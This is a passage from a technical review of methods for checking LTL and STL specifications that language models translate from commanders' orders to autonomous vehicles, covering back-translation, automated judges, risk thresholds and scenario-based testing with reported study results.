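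There is some evidence that such comparisons are easier. Kaufman and colleagues asked ten more programmers to think aloud while they judged assertions for five of the functions. When an assertion lined up with the description piece by piece, they compared the pieces and usually judged correctly. One function had to check, among other things, that three numbers were integers, and the wrong assertion omitted this condition. In the main experiment, 75% of the people who saw that assertion caught the error. This is encouraging because omissions were the most common error in Newcomb and Ochoa's count of failed translations. The comparison still cannot reveal a constraint that the commander never mentioned.

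Trained people can also do well on parts of the task. Bollin and Rauner-Reithmayer (2014), in *Formal Specification Comprehension*, tested 25 students near the end of a course on Z, a notation for specifying software. The students correctly answered 89% of questions about symbols and 79% of questions about "if–then" statements. They had the most trouble with operations that did not cover every situation, answering 63% of those questions correctly.

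*Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025) reports a more favourable result. People without training in logic used an interactive system to express the behaviour of an agent driving among other cars as temporal-logic queries, and they understood the output accurately. Some confused "behind" with "in front of", and some ignored the constraints in a query. The study shows that a good interface can make temporal logic usable for beginners. This is consistent with the capture-the-flag results, because understanding a query is easier than predicting everything a specification permits.

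Other differences make an operator's task harder. The experiments used clear goals, such as reaching a square within 30 steps, so participants always knew what counted as success. A commander's intent is vaguer, and an operator who isn't the commander knows it only second-hand. Real missions also need longer specifications. And the automatic checks will have removed many absurd formulas, so the wrong ones that remain will tend to look plausible.

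Based on their results, Siu and colleagues suggest that software could show several specifications and ask which is right, rather than asking whether one is right, so that "yes" is no longer the easy answer. They also suggest that it could show each specification with examples of what it permits. The low error rates for single traces support this second idea, and *Eventually, Understanding* (Prasad, Greenman and colleagues, 2026) reports that people with almost no knowledge of LTL could choose between formulas by judging traces alone.

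### What an imperfect review achieves

A review can be worth doing even if the reviewer misses most errors, but it achieves less than one might expect. Let w be the share of specifications that are wrong before the review. The reviewer rejects a share d of the wrong ones and a share f of the right ones. Among the specifications that the reviewer approves, the share that are still wrong is

`w(1 − d) / (w(1 − d) + (1 − w)(1 − f))`

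If 100 of 1,000 specifications are wrong, and a reviewer rejects 40% of the wrong ones and 10% of the right ones, the reviewer approves 60 wrong specifications and 810 right ones. Of the 870 approved, 6.9% are wrong, compared with 10% before the review.

| Reviewer | Wrong ones rejected | Right ones rejected | Approved ones that are still wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 0% | 0% | 10% |
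| Assumed reviewer | 40% | 10% | 6.9% |
| Programmers' rates from Kaufman and colleagues | 51 of 100 missed, so 49% | 26% | 7.1% |
| Two assumed reviewers, both of whom must approve | 64% | 19% | 4.7% |
| A much better reviewer | 90% | 10% | 1.2% |

The programmers caught more errors than the assumed reviewer but also rejected more correct specifications, so their approvals would be slightly less reliable. If a reviewer rejects correct and wrong specifications at the same rate, the review only adds delay, because 10% of the approved ones are still wrong.

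The row for two reviewers assumes that they make mistakes independently. The second reviewer helps less if both tend to make the same mistakes.

False alarms are a problem too, since 90 of the 130 specifications that the assumed reviewer rejects are correct. An operator who finds that more than two thirds of rejections were unnecessary may start to reject fewer specifications, and will then miss more of the wrong ones. It therefore helps to require a reason for each rejection, ideally a course of events that the formula allows but the commander would not want, or one that it forbids but the commander would accept.

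## Reading the specification back in plain language

With back-translation, the operator does not have to read the formula. A program describes the formula in plain language, and the operator compares the description with the order, much as a commander listens to a subordinate's backbrief. The procedure is a loop:

1. The translator turns the order into a formula.
2. A second program, the renderer, describes the formula in plain language. It receives the formula and nothing else.
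3. The operator compares the description with what the commander ordered and wants, and accepts the formula if they match.
4. If they do not match, the operator explains in plain language what is wrong.
5. The translator uses the correction to write a new formula, and the loop returns to step 2.

Suppose the translator turns the Line Bravo order into `hold U over`. Greenman and colleagues put `x U y` into English as "y eventually holds and x holds until that point", so this formula becomes "A threat is eventually over Line Bravo, and the vehicles hold position until that point." An operator who has never seen LTL can object that a threat may never come.

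The method depends on back-translation being easier than translation into formal language. *AIProver* (2026), which concerns the formalisation of mathematical research, gives a reason to expect this. A formal statement is complete and unambiguous, so back-translation only has to put its content into words. Translating into formal language requires working out what the writer left out, with no warning when a guess is wrong. This fits an early result in *Autoformalization with Large Language Models* (2022), where the language model Codex translated 29 of 38 formal statements (76%) into roughly correct English but succeeded only 25% of the time in the other direction.

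### Templates and language models as renderers

The simplest renderer has a fixed phrase for each operator, such as "at every step" for G, and combines them according to the formula's structure. It always describes the same formula the same way and never omits a clause. However, its descriptions of nested formulas are clumsy and can be ambiguous even though the formulas are not.

*Symbolic Informalization* (Ranta, 2026) describes a rule-based renderer for mathematics and the ambiguities that small English words cause. "A and B or C" can be read two ways. When Ranta asked people about "every number is not even", some took it to mean that not all numbers are even, and others that none are. "Every drone is not over the river" could likewise mean that all the drones are clear of the river or that at least one is. Ranta's system avoids such sentences and marks groups with paired words, so that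 "either A and B or C" differs from "A and either B or C".

The scope of a temporal operator can also be unclear in plain language. In "always the radio is silent and the lights are off", "always" may apply to both conditions or only to the radio. A template can settle this with a list: "At every step, both of these are true: the radio is silent; the lights are off."

A language model's descriptions are more natural but less predictable. *Autonomous Evaluation of LLMs for Truth Maintenance and Reasoning Tasks* (2024) points out that the same model can describe the same formula differently each time. According to *AIProver*, the usual failures are leaving something out and drifting from the exact meaning.

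Fluent wording can also bring back an ambiguity that the formula had resolved. The loose waypoint formula, `F (w1 and F (w2 and F w3))`, allows the route 2, 1, 2, 3. A language model might well describe it as "visit waypoints 1, 2 and 3 in order". Those are the words of the order, so the operator sees a perfect match. A more useful description is longer:

"At some step, a vehicle is at waypoint 1. At that step or later, a vehicle is at waypoint 2. At that step or later, a vehicle is at waypoint 3. Earlier visits to waypoints 2 and 3 are allowed."

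The last sentence follows from the formula, although it doesn't correspond to any part of it. It is what a commander with a jammer at waypoint 1 most needs to know.

Ranta notes that no program can check a description the way a proof checker checks a formal proof. A partial check is to translate the description into a second formula and have a solver compare it with the original. In *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026) did this for 227 rules of Texas traffic and wildlife law. Before any repairs, the two formulas were equivalent for 45% to 67% of the rules, depending on the model and the area of law. Exceptions were a recurring problem because the renderer sometimes restated them as positive rules, which reversed their meaning in the second formula. The same error could occur in orders that contain "unless".

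The solver's comparison does not use the original text, because the second formula comes from the description alone. If the first formula has lost "stay off the main road", the description will not mention the road, the second formula will omit it too, and the solver will report that the two formulas agree. Amrollahi and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. They also found that, by an automatic measure, rules that failed the check had drifted from the original text 1.4 to 2.5 times as often as rules that passed, perhaps because difficult rules tend to go wrong at every stage. But agreement most directly shows that the description conveys the formula, so someone still has to compare the description with the order.

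### Why the renderer should not see the order

A renderer that is given the order may repeat it instead of describing the formula. Suppose the order is "Get to the aid post and stay off the main road", but the formula is only `F aid_post`. A language model given both could easily write that the vehicles reach the aid post and stay off the main road. The operator would then approve the description without learning that the formula omits the road restriction.

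In *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, Newcomb and Ochoa had the model that translated a requirement explain its own formula by matching phrases in the requirement to parts of the formula. This helps a reader trace where each part came from, but it is weaker evidence of what the formula means than a description by a program that has seen only the formula.

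In *claimcheck*, Amster, Baker and colleagues (2026) measured the difference using 3,234 pairs, each with an English requirement and a formal statement, which was either a program contract or a mathematical theorem. Some pairs matched, and others had one side altered so that they did not. The researchers also reworded some formal statements without changing the meaning, so that a judge could not score well by spotting edits. One language model described each formal statement, and another, acting as the judge, compared the description with the requirement. For example, one contract was supposed to specify removing the first element of a list. According to the description, the result contained every element except the last, and the judge reported the mismatch.

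When the renderer was also given the requirement, the share of mismatched pairs that the judge caught fell by 6.0 to 8.8 percentage points. Giving the judge the formal statement alongside the description also made it less accurate.

The results are less one-sided in the comparison with a single model that sees both the requirement and the formal statement. Each score below is the average of two rates: the share of matching pairs accepted and the share of mismatched pairs rejected.

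| Method | Score across four formal languages |
|---|---|
| One model sees both sides | 80–84% |
| One model sees both sides and a list of common mismatches and harmless rewordings | 83–89% |
| Separate renderer and judge, with the same list | 88–93% |

Most of the gain over the second method came from fewer false alarms. For theorems in the language Lean, the separate renderer and judge caught 88.4% of the mismatches, while the single model with the list caught 95.9%. The lower catch rate is a drawback because approving a wrong formula on a mission usually does more harm than rejecting a right one. A stronger model, Gemini 3.7 Flash, scored 91% to 95% without any back-translation. Adding a description changed its score by less than a point compared with giving it the list, although the judge in that test also saw the formal statement. Amster and colleagues also cite an earlier comparison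 on Lean statements in which back-translation had an F1 score of 0.65 and direct judging had 0.85.

Automatic judges may therefore need back-translation less as models improve. Operators who cannot read formulas will still need it.

### Ye and Yin's test of the whole loop

*Feedback Makes Perfect* (Ye and Yin, 2026) reports the most favourable results for back-translation. Its test set contains 500 requirements that experts wrote for cars, warehouse vehicles, drones and smart homes. Of these, 335 were complete, 122 came from cases where experts had recorded a translation error, and 43 lacked something a formula needs, such as a threshold. Seven language models translated the requirements into STL, with up to ten rounds for each.

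In the main experiment, a language model played the user. An automatic judge compared each description with the requirement, and when they differed, the simulated user wrote a correction. For the 43 incomplete requirements, the simulated user had a version completed by an expert, so it could supply what was missing.

| Translator | Right at the first attempt | Accepted within ten rounds | Corrections per requirement |
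|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 6.8% | 7.8% | 8.34 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 17.6% | 48.0% | 5.34 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 45.2% | 76.0% | 2.83 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 86.4% | 98.0% | 0.41 |
| Qwen3.6-Flash | 81.4% | 99.0% | 0.32 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 89.0% | 99.2% | 0.20 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 88.6% | 99.2% | 0.19 |

The best models got about 89% right on the first attempt, and the four strongest reached 98.0% to 99.2% with corrections. Ye and Yin call these final figures accuracy, but the figures are the share of formulas that the judge accepted, so they are only as reliable as the judge.

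Two tests suggest that the judge was accurate. It agreed with experts on 398 of the 400 cases they had labelled (99.5%), accepting one of the 151 wrong formulas and rejecting one of the 249 right ones. With so few wrong formulas in the test, the judge's true rate of accepting them could be as high as about 4%. Experts also checked 634 formulas that the loop had accepted and confirmed 629 of them (99.2%). If that rate holds for the best translators, about 98.4% of requirements ended with a correct formula.

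Specific corrections helped more than a bare instruction to try again. On a smaller set, Qwen3.8-27B got 98% right with specific corrections and 88% with the bare instruction. Qwen2.5-7B got 76% and 50%, respectively.

In one successful case, the user required a projector room's blackout blind to stay closed for the next five minutes. The 3B model wrote `F[0,300] blind_closed`, which the renderer translated as saying that the blind would be closed at some point within the next 300 seconds. The user replied that the blind must stay closed the whole time. The model changed F to G, and the user accepted the new formula.

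The same model failed on a robot's morning routine. The robot had to stay still in a room for 15 minutes from 7:00, pick up food between 7:15 and 7:20, deliver it within two minutes of picking it up, and keep its speed below 2 m/s throughout. The first formula was

`F[0,15] (robot_moving = 0)`

The formula requires the robot to be still at one moment in the first 15 seconds. The model had used F (eventually) instead of G (always), treated minutes as seconds, and left out the food, the delivery and the speed limit. By the fourth round it had corrected the waiting period, but it then produced the same formula seven times in a row, although the user listed the missing requirements each time. The loop stopped after ten rounds without an accepted formula. The descriptions had exposed every omission, but the translator was too weak to use the corrections.

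Ye and Yin also ran 280 sessions with real users, in which each of the seven models translated the same 40 requirements. The users accepted a formula in 202 sessions (72%). With the four stronger models, they accepted a formula in 154 of 160 sessions, after fewer than one correction on average. These sessions measured acceptance rather than correctness, so a session in which the user overlooked an error in a description would still have counted as a success.

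### Errors that survive the loop

To measure the effect of a careless user, Ye and Yin had the judge wrongly accept formulas at a rate of 10%. With the 7B translator, the share of requirements that ended in acceptance rose to 92%, but the share that ended with a correct formula fell from 76% to 62.5%. With the strongest translator, every requirement ended in acceptance, and 97.4% of the formulas were correct, down from 99.5%. Accuracy falls more with weak translators because they produce more wrong formulas for the user to accept.

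Real reviewers may be much more lenient than that. The programmers whom Kaufman and colleagues tested approved about half of the wrong assertions they saw. If an operator approved half of the wrong descriptions, and the translator was right 89% of the time, 5.5 of every 100 orders would end with a wrong formula in the first round alone.

The renderer can also make mistakes. One requirement applied whenever solar generation was greater than household demand. The translator got the formula right immediately, but the renderer described "greater than" as "not equal to". The simulated user objected, the translator produced the same correct formula again, and this continued for ten rounds until the loop ended without the user's approval. This mistake only wasted time, but a renderer that made a wrong formula sound right would do more harm.

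Two formulas that the judge accepted show how that could happen. One requirement was that whenever a driver presses the hazard switch or the car places an emergency call, the hazard lights start flashing within half a second. After seven rounds the judge accepted this formula:

`(switch implies F[0,0.5] flash) and (call implies F[0,0.5] flash)`

As printed, the formula has no G in front of it, so it covers only the first instant, like the wrong formula for the radar order. The renderer's output stated that both rules must hold but not when, so a reader could miss the problem.

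The other requirement was that a drone reach a band of altitudes within 40 seconds and stay there for the next five minutes. The first formula, from the 27B model, was correct:

`F[0,40] (band and G[0,300] band)`

The simulated user rejected it, and pointed out that the drone may be outside the band before it arrives, which the formula already allowed. In the eighth round the judge accepted

`(not band) U[0,40] (band and G[0,300] band)`

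Ye and Yin define U so that the left side must stay true up to and including the moment when the right side comes true. The drone would therefore have to be outside the band and inside it at the same moment, so no flight can satisfy the formula. A satisfiability check would have caught this. The translator had been right at first, and the correction loop led it to this unusable formula, so the automatic checks are worth repeating after every correction.

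### Letting a program decide which translations to trust

In *SCP-NL2TL*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) used back-translation with a program, instead of a user, deciding whether to accept or withhold each translation. Their results are much less encouraging.

For STL, GPT-5.2 translated the instructions after seeing 20 examples, and 48% of its formulas were wrong. The same model then described each formula, and GPT-5.4 compared the description with the instruction, scoring logical structure, temporal operators, time limits and overall meaning from 0 to 100. Translations with lower average scores were treated as more suspicious.

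The researchers measured how well this suspicion score separates wrong translations from right ones using AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong translation has a higher score than a randomly chosen right one, with a tie counting as half. A score that ranks at random has an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect one has 1. Back-translation reached 0.634 on STL. A judge that compared the formula directly with the instruction did about as well, at 0.630.

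The researchers then added repeated sampling. The translator translates the same instruction five times, and a program groups equivalent formulas. If the largest group contains three of the five, the suspicion score is 1 − 3/5 = 0.4. This score had an AUROC of 0.655, and averaging it with the back-translation score raised the AUROC to 0.706.

The combination works better because the two methods find different errors. The translations were wrong 77.8% of the time when the five formulas disagreed, and still wrong 37.5% of the time when they agreed. Repeated sampling can't detect the errors that occur when the formulas agree. Back-translation caught some of them, although its AUROC on the cases with agreement was only 0.600.

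### Setting the acceptance threshold

A suspicion score needs a cut-off. Wang and colleagues choose it with a set of calibration cases, which are instructions whose correct formulas are known. If there are n calibration cases, and k of them are wrong translations that a given cut-off would accept, the cut-off is allowed only if

`(k + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ risk budget`

The program picks the loosest cut-off that meets this condition. With 600 calibration cases and a budget of 10%, k can be at most 59, because 60/601 is just under 10% and 61/601 is just over. The added 1 counts the next, unseen order as if it were an accepted error. It also prevents claims of very low risk based on little evidence, so a 1% budget requires at least 99 calibration cases even if the cut-off accepts no errors among them.

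If future orders resemble the calibration cases, the rule keeps the average risk within the budget. But the budget is a share of all inputs, including those the program withholds. At a budget of 10%, the combined score accepted 34.7% of the STL translations. At that rate, the program would accept formulas for 347 of 1,000 orders, and the budget would allow up to 100 of those formulas, or about 29%, to be wrong. A commander who hears "10% risk" would probably expect at most one in ten accepted formulas to be wrong.

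Guaranteeing one in ten would require a budget of 3.5% or less. The lowest budget the combined score could meet on these data was 4.8%, so the program would have to withhold everything. On LTL instructions, where at least half of the translations were wrong, the program accepted nothing even at 10%. That is the right response to a translator that bad, but it leaves the operator without a specification.

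Orders from a new theatre or for a new kind of vehicle may not resemble the calibration cases, in which case the guarantee no longer applies. Wang and colleagues therefore add a filter that holds back unusual instructions before translation, though it cannot detect every change.

### Why the results differ

For a judge that answers only "accept" or "reject", AUROC equals the average of the share of correct formulas it accepts and the share of incorrect ones it rejects. This allows a rough comparison of the studies on one scale.

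| Study | Material | AUROC of back-translation |
|---|---|---|
| Ye and Yin | STL for vehicles and smart homes | 0.995 |
| Amster and colleagues | Program contracts and theorems | 0.88–0.93 |
| Wang and colleagues | SpaTiaL, a logic of spatial relations between objects | 0.871 |
| Wang and colleagues | LTL | 0.693 |
| Wang and colleagues | STL | 0.634 |

The two translators made different kinds of mistakes. For SpaTiaL, Wang and colleagues used a model trained for the task, which was wrong about 15% of the time. In one error, it wrote a window of 20 to 30 time units instead of a ten-unit period, and a wrong number is easy to spot in a description. On the shortest LTL instructions, nearly all of GPT-5.2's errors were in the choice or scope of an operator. A description of such a formula sounds plausible whether or not the formula is correct. Back-translation did little better than chance on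 these instructions (0.558), but reached 0.803 on instructions with at least four propositions.

The tasks also differed in how much ordinary knowledge could help the judges. Ye and Yin's requirements concern blinds, brakes and batteries, so a judge can use ordinary knowledge of what people want from them. The STL and LTL instructions in the other study contain placeholders such as `prop_1`, so a judge has no such knowledge to use.

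The reference formulas are a third reason. Wang and colleagues found that 114 instructions in their benchmark have conflicting references, so a translation that matches one reference is wrong according to the other. Another instruction says that if one thing is true then so is another, and that "this scenario" has to hold for the first 3 to 12 time units. GPT-5.2 measured the window from the start of the run, while the reference measures it from each moment when the condition is true. The instruction can be read either way, so a judge that accepts both isn't obviously mistaken. In Ye and Yin's project, experts reviewed each other's requirements, raised 123 objections, and revised or removed the disputed cases.

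Finally, Ye and Yin's judge combined fixed rules with a vote among three models and rejected a formula for a single mismatch. The other study averaged four marks, so the other three could partly offset a low mark for a serious error. This difference probably explains only a small part of the gap, because averaging three ways of judging raised the AUROC on STL only to 0.656.

Spoken orders to vehicles, like Ye and Yin's requirements, concern real places and objects. But nobody has reviewed the spoken orders for ambiguity, and the automatic judges did worst on ambiguity. Until someone has tested a judge on such orders, its approval is not a good reason to skip checking with the operator.

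### Matching the order and meeting the intent

An operator reading a description has to judge whether the formula matches what the commander ordered, and whether what the formula requires is enough for what the commander wants. Back-translation helps mainly with the first judgment.

To check that the plain-language description matches the order, the operator compares the two clause by clause in both directions, as *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (2026) does automatically for statements about programs. Suppose the order is "Get to the aid post and stay off the main road", and the description reads "A vehicle reaches the aid post at some step and returns to base afterwards." When the operator looks for each part of the order in the description, the main road is missing, so the translator has left something out. Checking the description against the order then turns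 up a return to base that nobody ordered. Checking in only one direction would miss one of these errors.

Comparing the description with the order cannot reveal what the order left out. The description "At some step, a vehicle reaches the far bank" matches the order "Get to the far bank", but neither mentions the firing range.

Ye and Yin argue that people correct such gaps as soon as they see the consequences, and a description can sometimes prompt this. A commander who reads "at some step" may realise that the vehicle has to arrive within the hour. A renderer can help by spelling out what each operator leaves open. For `hold W over`, it could write:

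"The vehicles hold position until a threat is over Line Bravo. If that never happens, they hold for the whole mission. Once it happens, this rule no longer restricts them."

The last sentence invites the commander to decide what the vehicles should do next, which the order never settled.

But a renderer can't list every place the vehicles may enter or everything they may do there. A commander who reads only that a vehicle reaches the far bank would have to work out which routes the formula permits and recall what lies along them to notice the firing range. In the experiment by Siu and colleagues, people were no better at predicting what a specification allows when they read it in English than when they read it in symbols.

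## Testing the specification with short scenarios

A commander who could not list everything a formula permits can usually still judge a single course of events, and scenario testing relies on this. Someone describes a short scenario, the commander accepts or rejects it, and a program computes whether the formula allows it. The formula is too loose if it allows a scenario the commander rejects, and too strict if it forbids one the commander accepts.

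The commander doesn't need to know logic to judge a trace, and the program can check exactly whether the trace satisfies the specification. Greenman and colleagues asked people to work out whether each trace satisfied a formula, whereas a commander only has to compare it with what he or she wants.

People who know the commander's intent can write scenarios before anyone has seen the formula. A program can also generate them by searching for sequences of events that satisfy one of two formulas but not the other.

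### Scenarios written before anyone sees the formula

In the earlier example, four drones must watch a river crossing until another team relieves them, and they must stay off the east bank. The translator writes this as `(watch W relieved) and G (not east)`. Suppose a staff officer had already written five scenarios and the commander had judged them.

| Course of events | Commander | Formula |
|---|---|---|
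| Another team arrives at dawn, and the drones leave. | accepts | allows |
| No relief comes, and the drones watch all night. | accepts | allows |
| The relief arrives, and the drones fly home over the east bank. | rejects | forbids |
| One drone lands to change its battery while the other three watch. | accepts | forbids, if `watch` means that all four are watching |
| The engineers move two kilometres upstream, and the drones keep watching the old crossing. | rejects | allows |

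The battery scenario shows that someone has to define `watch` more carefully. The move upstream and the night without relief produce the same trace, with `watch` true and `relieved` and `east` false at every step. The commander accepts one and rejects the other, so no formula built from only these three propositions can match both answers. The specification needs a new proposition about where the engineers are.

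It is best to write such scenarios early, because someone who has just read a formula is likely to think mainly of the cases it covers. The "what if" questions from the briefings are a good source. Unacceptable scenarios are harder to write than acceptable ones. *Interactive Synthesis of Temporal Specifications from Examples and Natural Language* (Gavran, Darulova and Majumdar, 2020) notes that users can easily show a robot doing a task but are confused when asked to show how not to do it. It may help to ask how the vehicles could follow the order exactly and still ruin the mission.

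A commander who forgot the firing range when giving the order may forget it again when writing scenarios. Someone with different responsibilities, such as the officer in charge of the range, is more likely to think of it.

### Computing a scenario that separates two formulas

Suppose the translator has produced both main readings of the Line Bravo order: `hold W over`, in which the first crossing ends the waiting for good, and `G ((not over) implies hold)`, in which the vehicles must hold whenever the area is clear. A distinguishing scenario is a trace that one of them allows and the other forbids. A program can find one as follows:

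1. It translates each formula into an automaton, whose state records what matters about the trace so far. For the W formula, the states are "waiting", "free" (a threat has crossed) and "failed" (the vehicles left too early). For the G formula, they are "intact" and "broken".
2. It runs the two automata side by side on the same trace, so that each combined state is a pair. The start is "waiting, intact".
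3. It marks the pairs in which exactly one of the formulas accepts the trace.
4. It tries all traces of one step, then all traces of two steps, and so on. The first trace to reach a marked pair is a shortest distinguishing scenario.

| Current pair | What happens next | New pair |
|---|---|---|
| waiting, intact | No threat is over the line, and the vehicles hold. | waiting, intact |
| waiting, intact | A threat is over the line. | free, intact |
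| waiting, intact | No threat is over the line, and the vehicles do not hold. | failed, broken |
| free, intact | A threat is over the line, or the vehicles hold. | free, intact |
| free, intact | No threat is over the line, and the vehicles do not hold. | **free, broken** |

In the pair "free, broken", the W formula accepts the trace and the G formula rejects it. The shortest route there has a threat over the line at step 0, then no threat and the vehicles not holding at step 1. If the program had explored every pair without reaching a marked one, the formulas would be equivalent and there would be nothing to ask. Formulas that require something to happen eventually also need a search for loops. For example, `hold U over` and `hold W over` differ only on missions where the vehicles hold forever and no threat ever comes.

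The shortest trace is not always the best question. This one starts with a threat already over the line, so a commander might reject it for reasons that have nothing to do with the withdrawal. The program can require a quiet start instead and leave some time between events:

| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threat over the line | no | no | no | yes | yes | no | no |
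| Vehicles holding | yes | yes | yes | no | no | no | no |

The vehicles hold at every step before the threat crosses at step 3, so the W formula allows this trace. The G formula forbids it, because at step 5 the threat has withdrawn and the vehicles are not holding. With steps of one minute, the commander would hear:

"Your vehicles are holding position. After three minutes, an enemy scout crosses Line Bravo, and your vehicles leave their positions. Two minutes later the scout withdraws. Your vehicles do not hold position again for the rest of the mission. Is that acceptable?"

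If the commander answers "yes", that rules out the G formula, and "no" rules out the W formula, but neither answer proves the remaining formula right. A commander might say no because the vehicles should have stayed and reported the scout, which the G formula doesn't require either. The operator should therefore ask why, since the reason may point to a formula nobody has written yet.

### How many questions it takes

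A yes-or-no answer can at best halve the number of candidates, so narrowing eight to one takes at least three questions in the worst case. It can take seven if each answer removes only one candidate.

The Line Bravo order can produce eight candidates from just three unclear points, and one scenario settles each point:

| Scenario | What "acceptable" means |
|---|---|
| A threat crosses and withdraws, and the vehicles do not hold again. | The first crossing ends the waiting for good. |
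| No threat comes. New tasking arrives, and the vehicles leave. | New tasking releases the vehicles. |
| A threat is over the line from the start and stays there. The vehicles never hold. | A threat that is already there counts as having crossed. |

A scenario rarely splits the candidate specifications evenly. *Choose, Don't Label* (Barnaby, Ding and colleagues, 2026) scores a question by the share of candidates it is sure to remove, which is one minus the share in the largest group that gives the same answer. With eight candidates, a scenario that four of them allow scores 50%, and one that a single candidate allows scores 12.5%. *Information-theoretic User Interaction* (Tiwari, Radhakrishna and colleagues, 2020) shows that finding the best questions is hard in general. Its method asks, at each step, the question whose answer is least predictable.

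### Altered copies of a single formula

When the translator produces only one formula, a program can make altered copies to compare it with. Each scenario that satisfies either the original or an altered copy, but not both, tests one detail of the original. For "Get to the aid post and stay off the main road", the formula is `F aid_post and G (not road)`.

| Alteration | Altered formula | Distinguishing scenario |
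|---|---|---|
| Drop a clause | `F aid_post` | The vehicle crosses the main road once on its way to the aid post. |
| Swap an operator | `F aid_post and F (not road)` | The same |
| End the restriction early | `(not road) U aid_post` | The vehicle avoids the main road until it reaches the aid post, then drives home along it. |
| Add a clause | `F aid_post and G (not road) and G (not range)` | The vehicle crosses the firing range on its way. |

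The commander should reject the first scenario, and that answer rules out two altered copies of the formula. It is less obvious whether the commander should accept the drive home. If they do, they only wanted to keep the vehicle off the road on the way out, and the original formula is too strict.

The added clause is most useful for constraints that nobody mentioned. A program could go through the restricted areas on the map, add "stay out" for each one a vehicle might enter, and ask about it. It would then ask about the forgotten firing range, provided the range is on the map. To limit the number of questions, the program could ask only about areas near likely routes.

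Common misreadings are another good source of alterations. For example, people and translators mistakenly swap W for U or leave out a G.

### Learning the formula from the answers

With enough judged scenarios, a program can search for the formula. Tumova and colleagues describe learning from examples of good and sometimes bad behaviour as one of the two main ways to design a temporal-logic specification. The program looks for a small formula that is true on every accepted trace and false on every rejected one. Small formulas are preferred because a large one could just list the accepted traces.

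A formula can fit all the examples and still be wrong. *Constrained LTL Specification Learning from Examples* (Zhang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) describes a robot that moves between areas A, B and R, where R is dangerous. In the accepted trace, the robot visits A and then B. In the rejected one, it starts in B, enters R and never leaves. A learner may return a formula that requires the robot to start in A and then stay in B forever, although the developer only wanted to keep the robot from getting stuck in R.

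Adding more examples of the same kind may not help. In another case from the paper, every run of a program starts in the same state, so a formula that describes only that state fits all the accepted runs, however many there are. The researchers' tool therefore lets experts restrict the form of the answer, for instance to rules that begin with "always".

It is more efficient to choose each example so that it distinguishes between the remaining candidate formulas. Gavran and colleagues built LtlTalk, which learns robot tasks from a sentence and one demonstration. For "take one red item from (7,4)", it generated four candidates. It first showed the robot taking a green item. The user rejected this, which eliminated the candidate that allowed any colour. It then showed the robot taking one of two red items without crossing water. The user accepted this, which eliminated two more candidates and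 left the right formula.

In 50 runs on ten tasks, LtlTalk used an average of 2.4 questions per run. The right formula was its first candidate in only 15 runs but was among its five candidates in 38. The questions identified it in all 38. In the other 12 runs, LtlTalk never generated the right formula, so the questions could not have identified it.

Roy and Huang (2026), in *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries*, addressed this problem by generating every formula up to a given size. Their program works as follows:

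1. It asks for verdicts on ten initial traces.
2. It generates all formulas up to the size limit and keeps those that agree with the verdicts. The smallest becomes the current guess.
3. It picks a rival and searches for a trace on which the rival and the guess disagree. If there is none, the two are equivalent, and it discards the rival without asking anything.
4. Otherwise it asks for a verdict on the trace and removes every formula that disagrees with the answer. If the guess was wrong, the rival replaces it.
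5. It stops when no remaining formula differs in meaning from the guess.

The program usually searches for a trace without building whole automata. After each step, it works out what each formula still requires of the rest of the trace. For example, it might compare `silent U bank` with `F bank`. If the vehicle is neither radio silent nor at the bank in the first step, `silent U bank` can no longer come true, but `F bank` still can. If the vehicle then reaches the bank, the trace satisfies `F bank` but not `silent U bank`.

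Roy and Huang tested 36 target formulas. For 20 of them, the program could ask about any sequence of events. The other 16 came from simulated settings, including an office, a taxi service and rooms with locked doors, and for these the program could ask only about sequences that could happen there. A computer that knew the target formula gave the verdicts without error.

| Size of target formula | Average number of traces judged, any sequence allowed | Average time |
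|---|---|---|
| 2, such as `F a` | 10.6 | 0.01 seconds |
| 5, such as `G (a implies F b)` | 15.7 | 0.1 seconds |
| 7, such as `G ((a and b) implies X c)` | 20.9 | 7.9 seconds |

The program identified the target in every run. Over all sizes, it needed an average of 16.2 verdicts when any sequence was allowed and 12.5 in the simulated settings. Both averages include the initial traces. For targets of size 7, it needed about 21 verdicts, which is very few given that it generated about four million formulas per run, though many were equivalent.

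A faster version compared the guess with only three alternatives at a time and stopped when none of them led to a question. It found the target in 64 to 100 of 100 runs with unrestricted sequences and in 40 to 64 of 80 runs in the simulated settings, depending on how it ranked the alternatives. With unrestricted sequences, it did worst when it compared the most similar formulas first, because many of these were the same formula written differently. Running out of questions about a few close alternatives is therefore a poor reason to approve a specification.

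Random scenarios exposed far fewer of these failures than computed ones. In the simulated settings, 60 random tests exposed only three of the 135 wrong formulas, and 300 tests exposed 21. The formulas that went undetected disagreed with the target on at most 0.2% of random runs, but on a mission those rare cases could include an ambush.

The method does not yet scale to full mission specifications. Raising the size limit to 9 produced 31.4 million formulas and took 70 seconds and 3.4 gigabytes of memory. One reading of the Line Bravo order, `((not over) implies hold) W task`, has size 10 when written with the program's operators, which don't include W. For now, comparing a handful of candidates or checking one clause at a time is more practical.

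The program can also ask for hints, such as whether something required is missing. When it used correct hints to narrow the search, it needed 10% to 16% fewer verdicts. Wrong hints used this way reduced its success rate to between 54% and 74%, because they could exclude the right formula. Wrong hints that only changed the order of comparison did not harm the full search. A commander's passing remark should likewise influence which question comes first but should not rule anything out.

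### How well people choose by example

The best evidence from people is in *Meaningful Human-in-the-Loop Checking of GenAI Synthesis for Restricted Languages*, by Prasad, Austen and colleagues. Their tool PICK takes several candidate formulas and shows people pairs of scenarios to accept or reject. Each answer counts for or against every candidate it applies to, and PICK removes a candidate once two answers count against it.

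They tested it on regular expressions, which are patterns for text such as valid dates, and on rules about who may access which files. One group of 50 people chose a candidate directly from a list. Two other groups of 50 judged scenarios, one with the list in view and one without it.

| Task | Chose from the list | Judged scenarios (two groups) |
|---|---|---|
| Strings of a's and b's | 22% | 60%, 72% |
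| Times of day | 62% | 66%, 84% |
| Dates, with no correct candidate | 26% | 70%, 66% |
| Variable names | 50% | 58%, 58% |
| Access to accounts | 40% | 66%, 70% |
| Access to grades | 46% | 68%, 66% |
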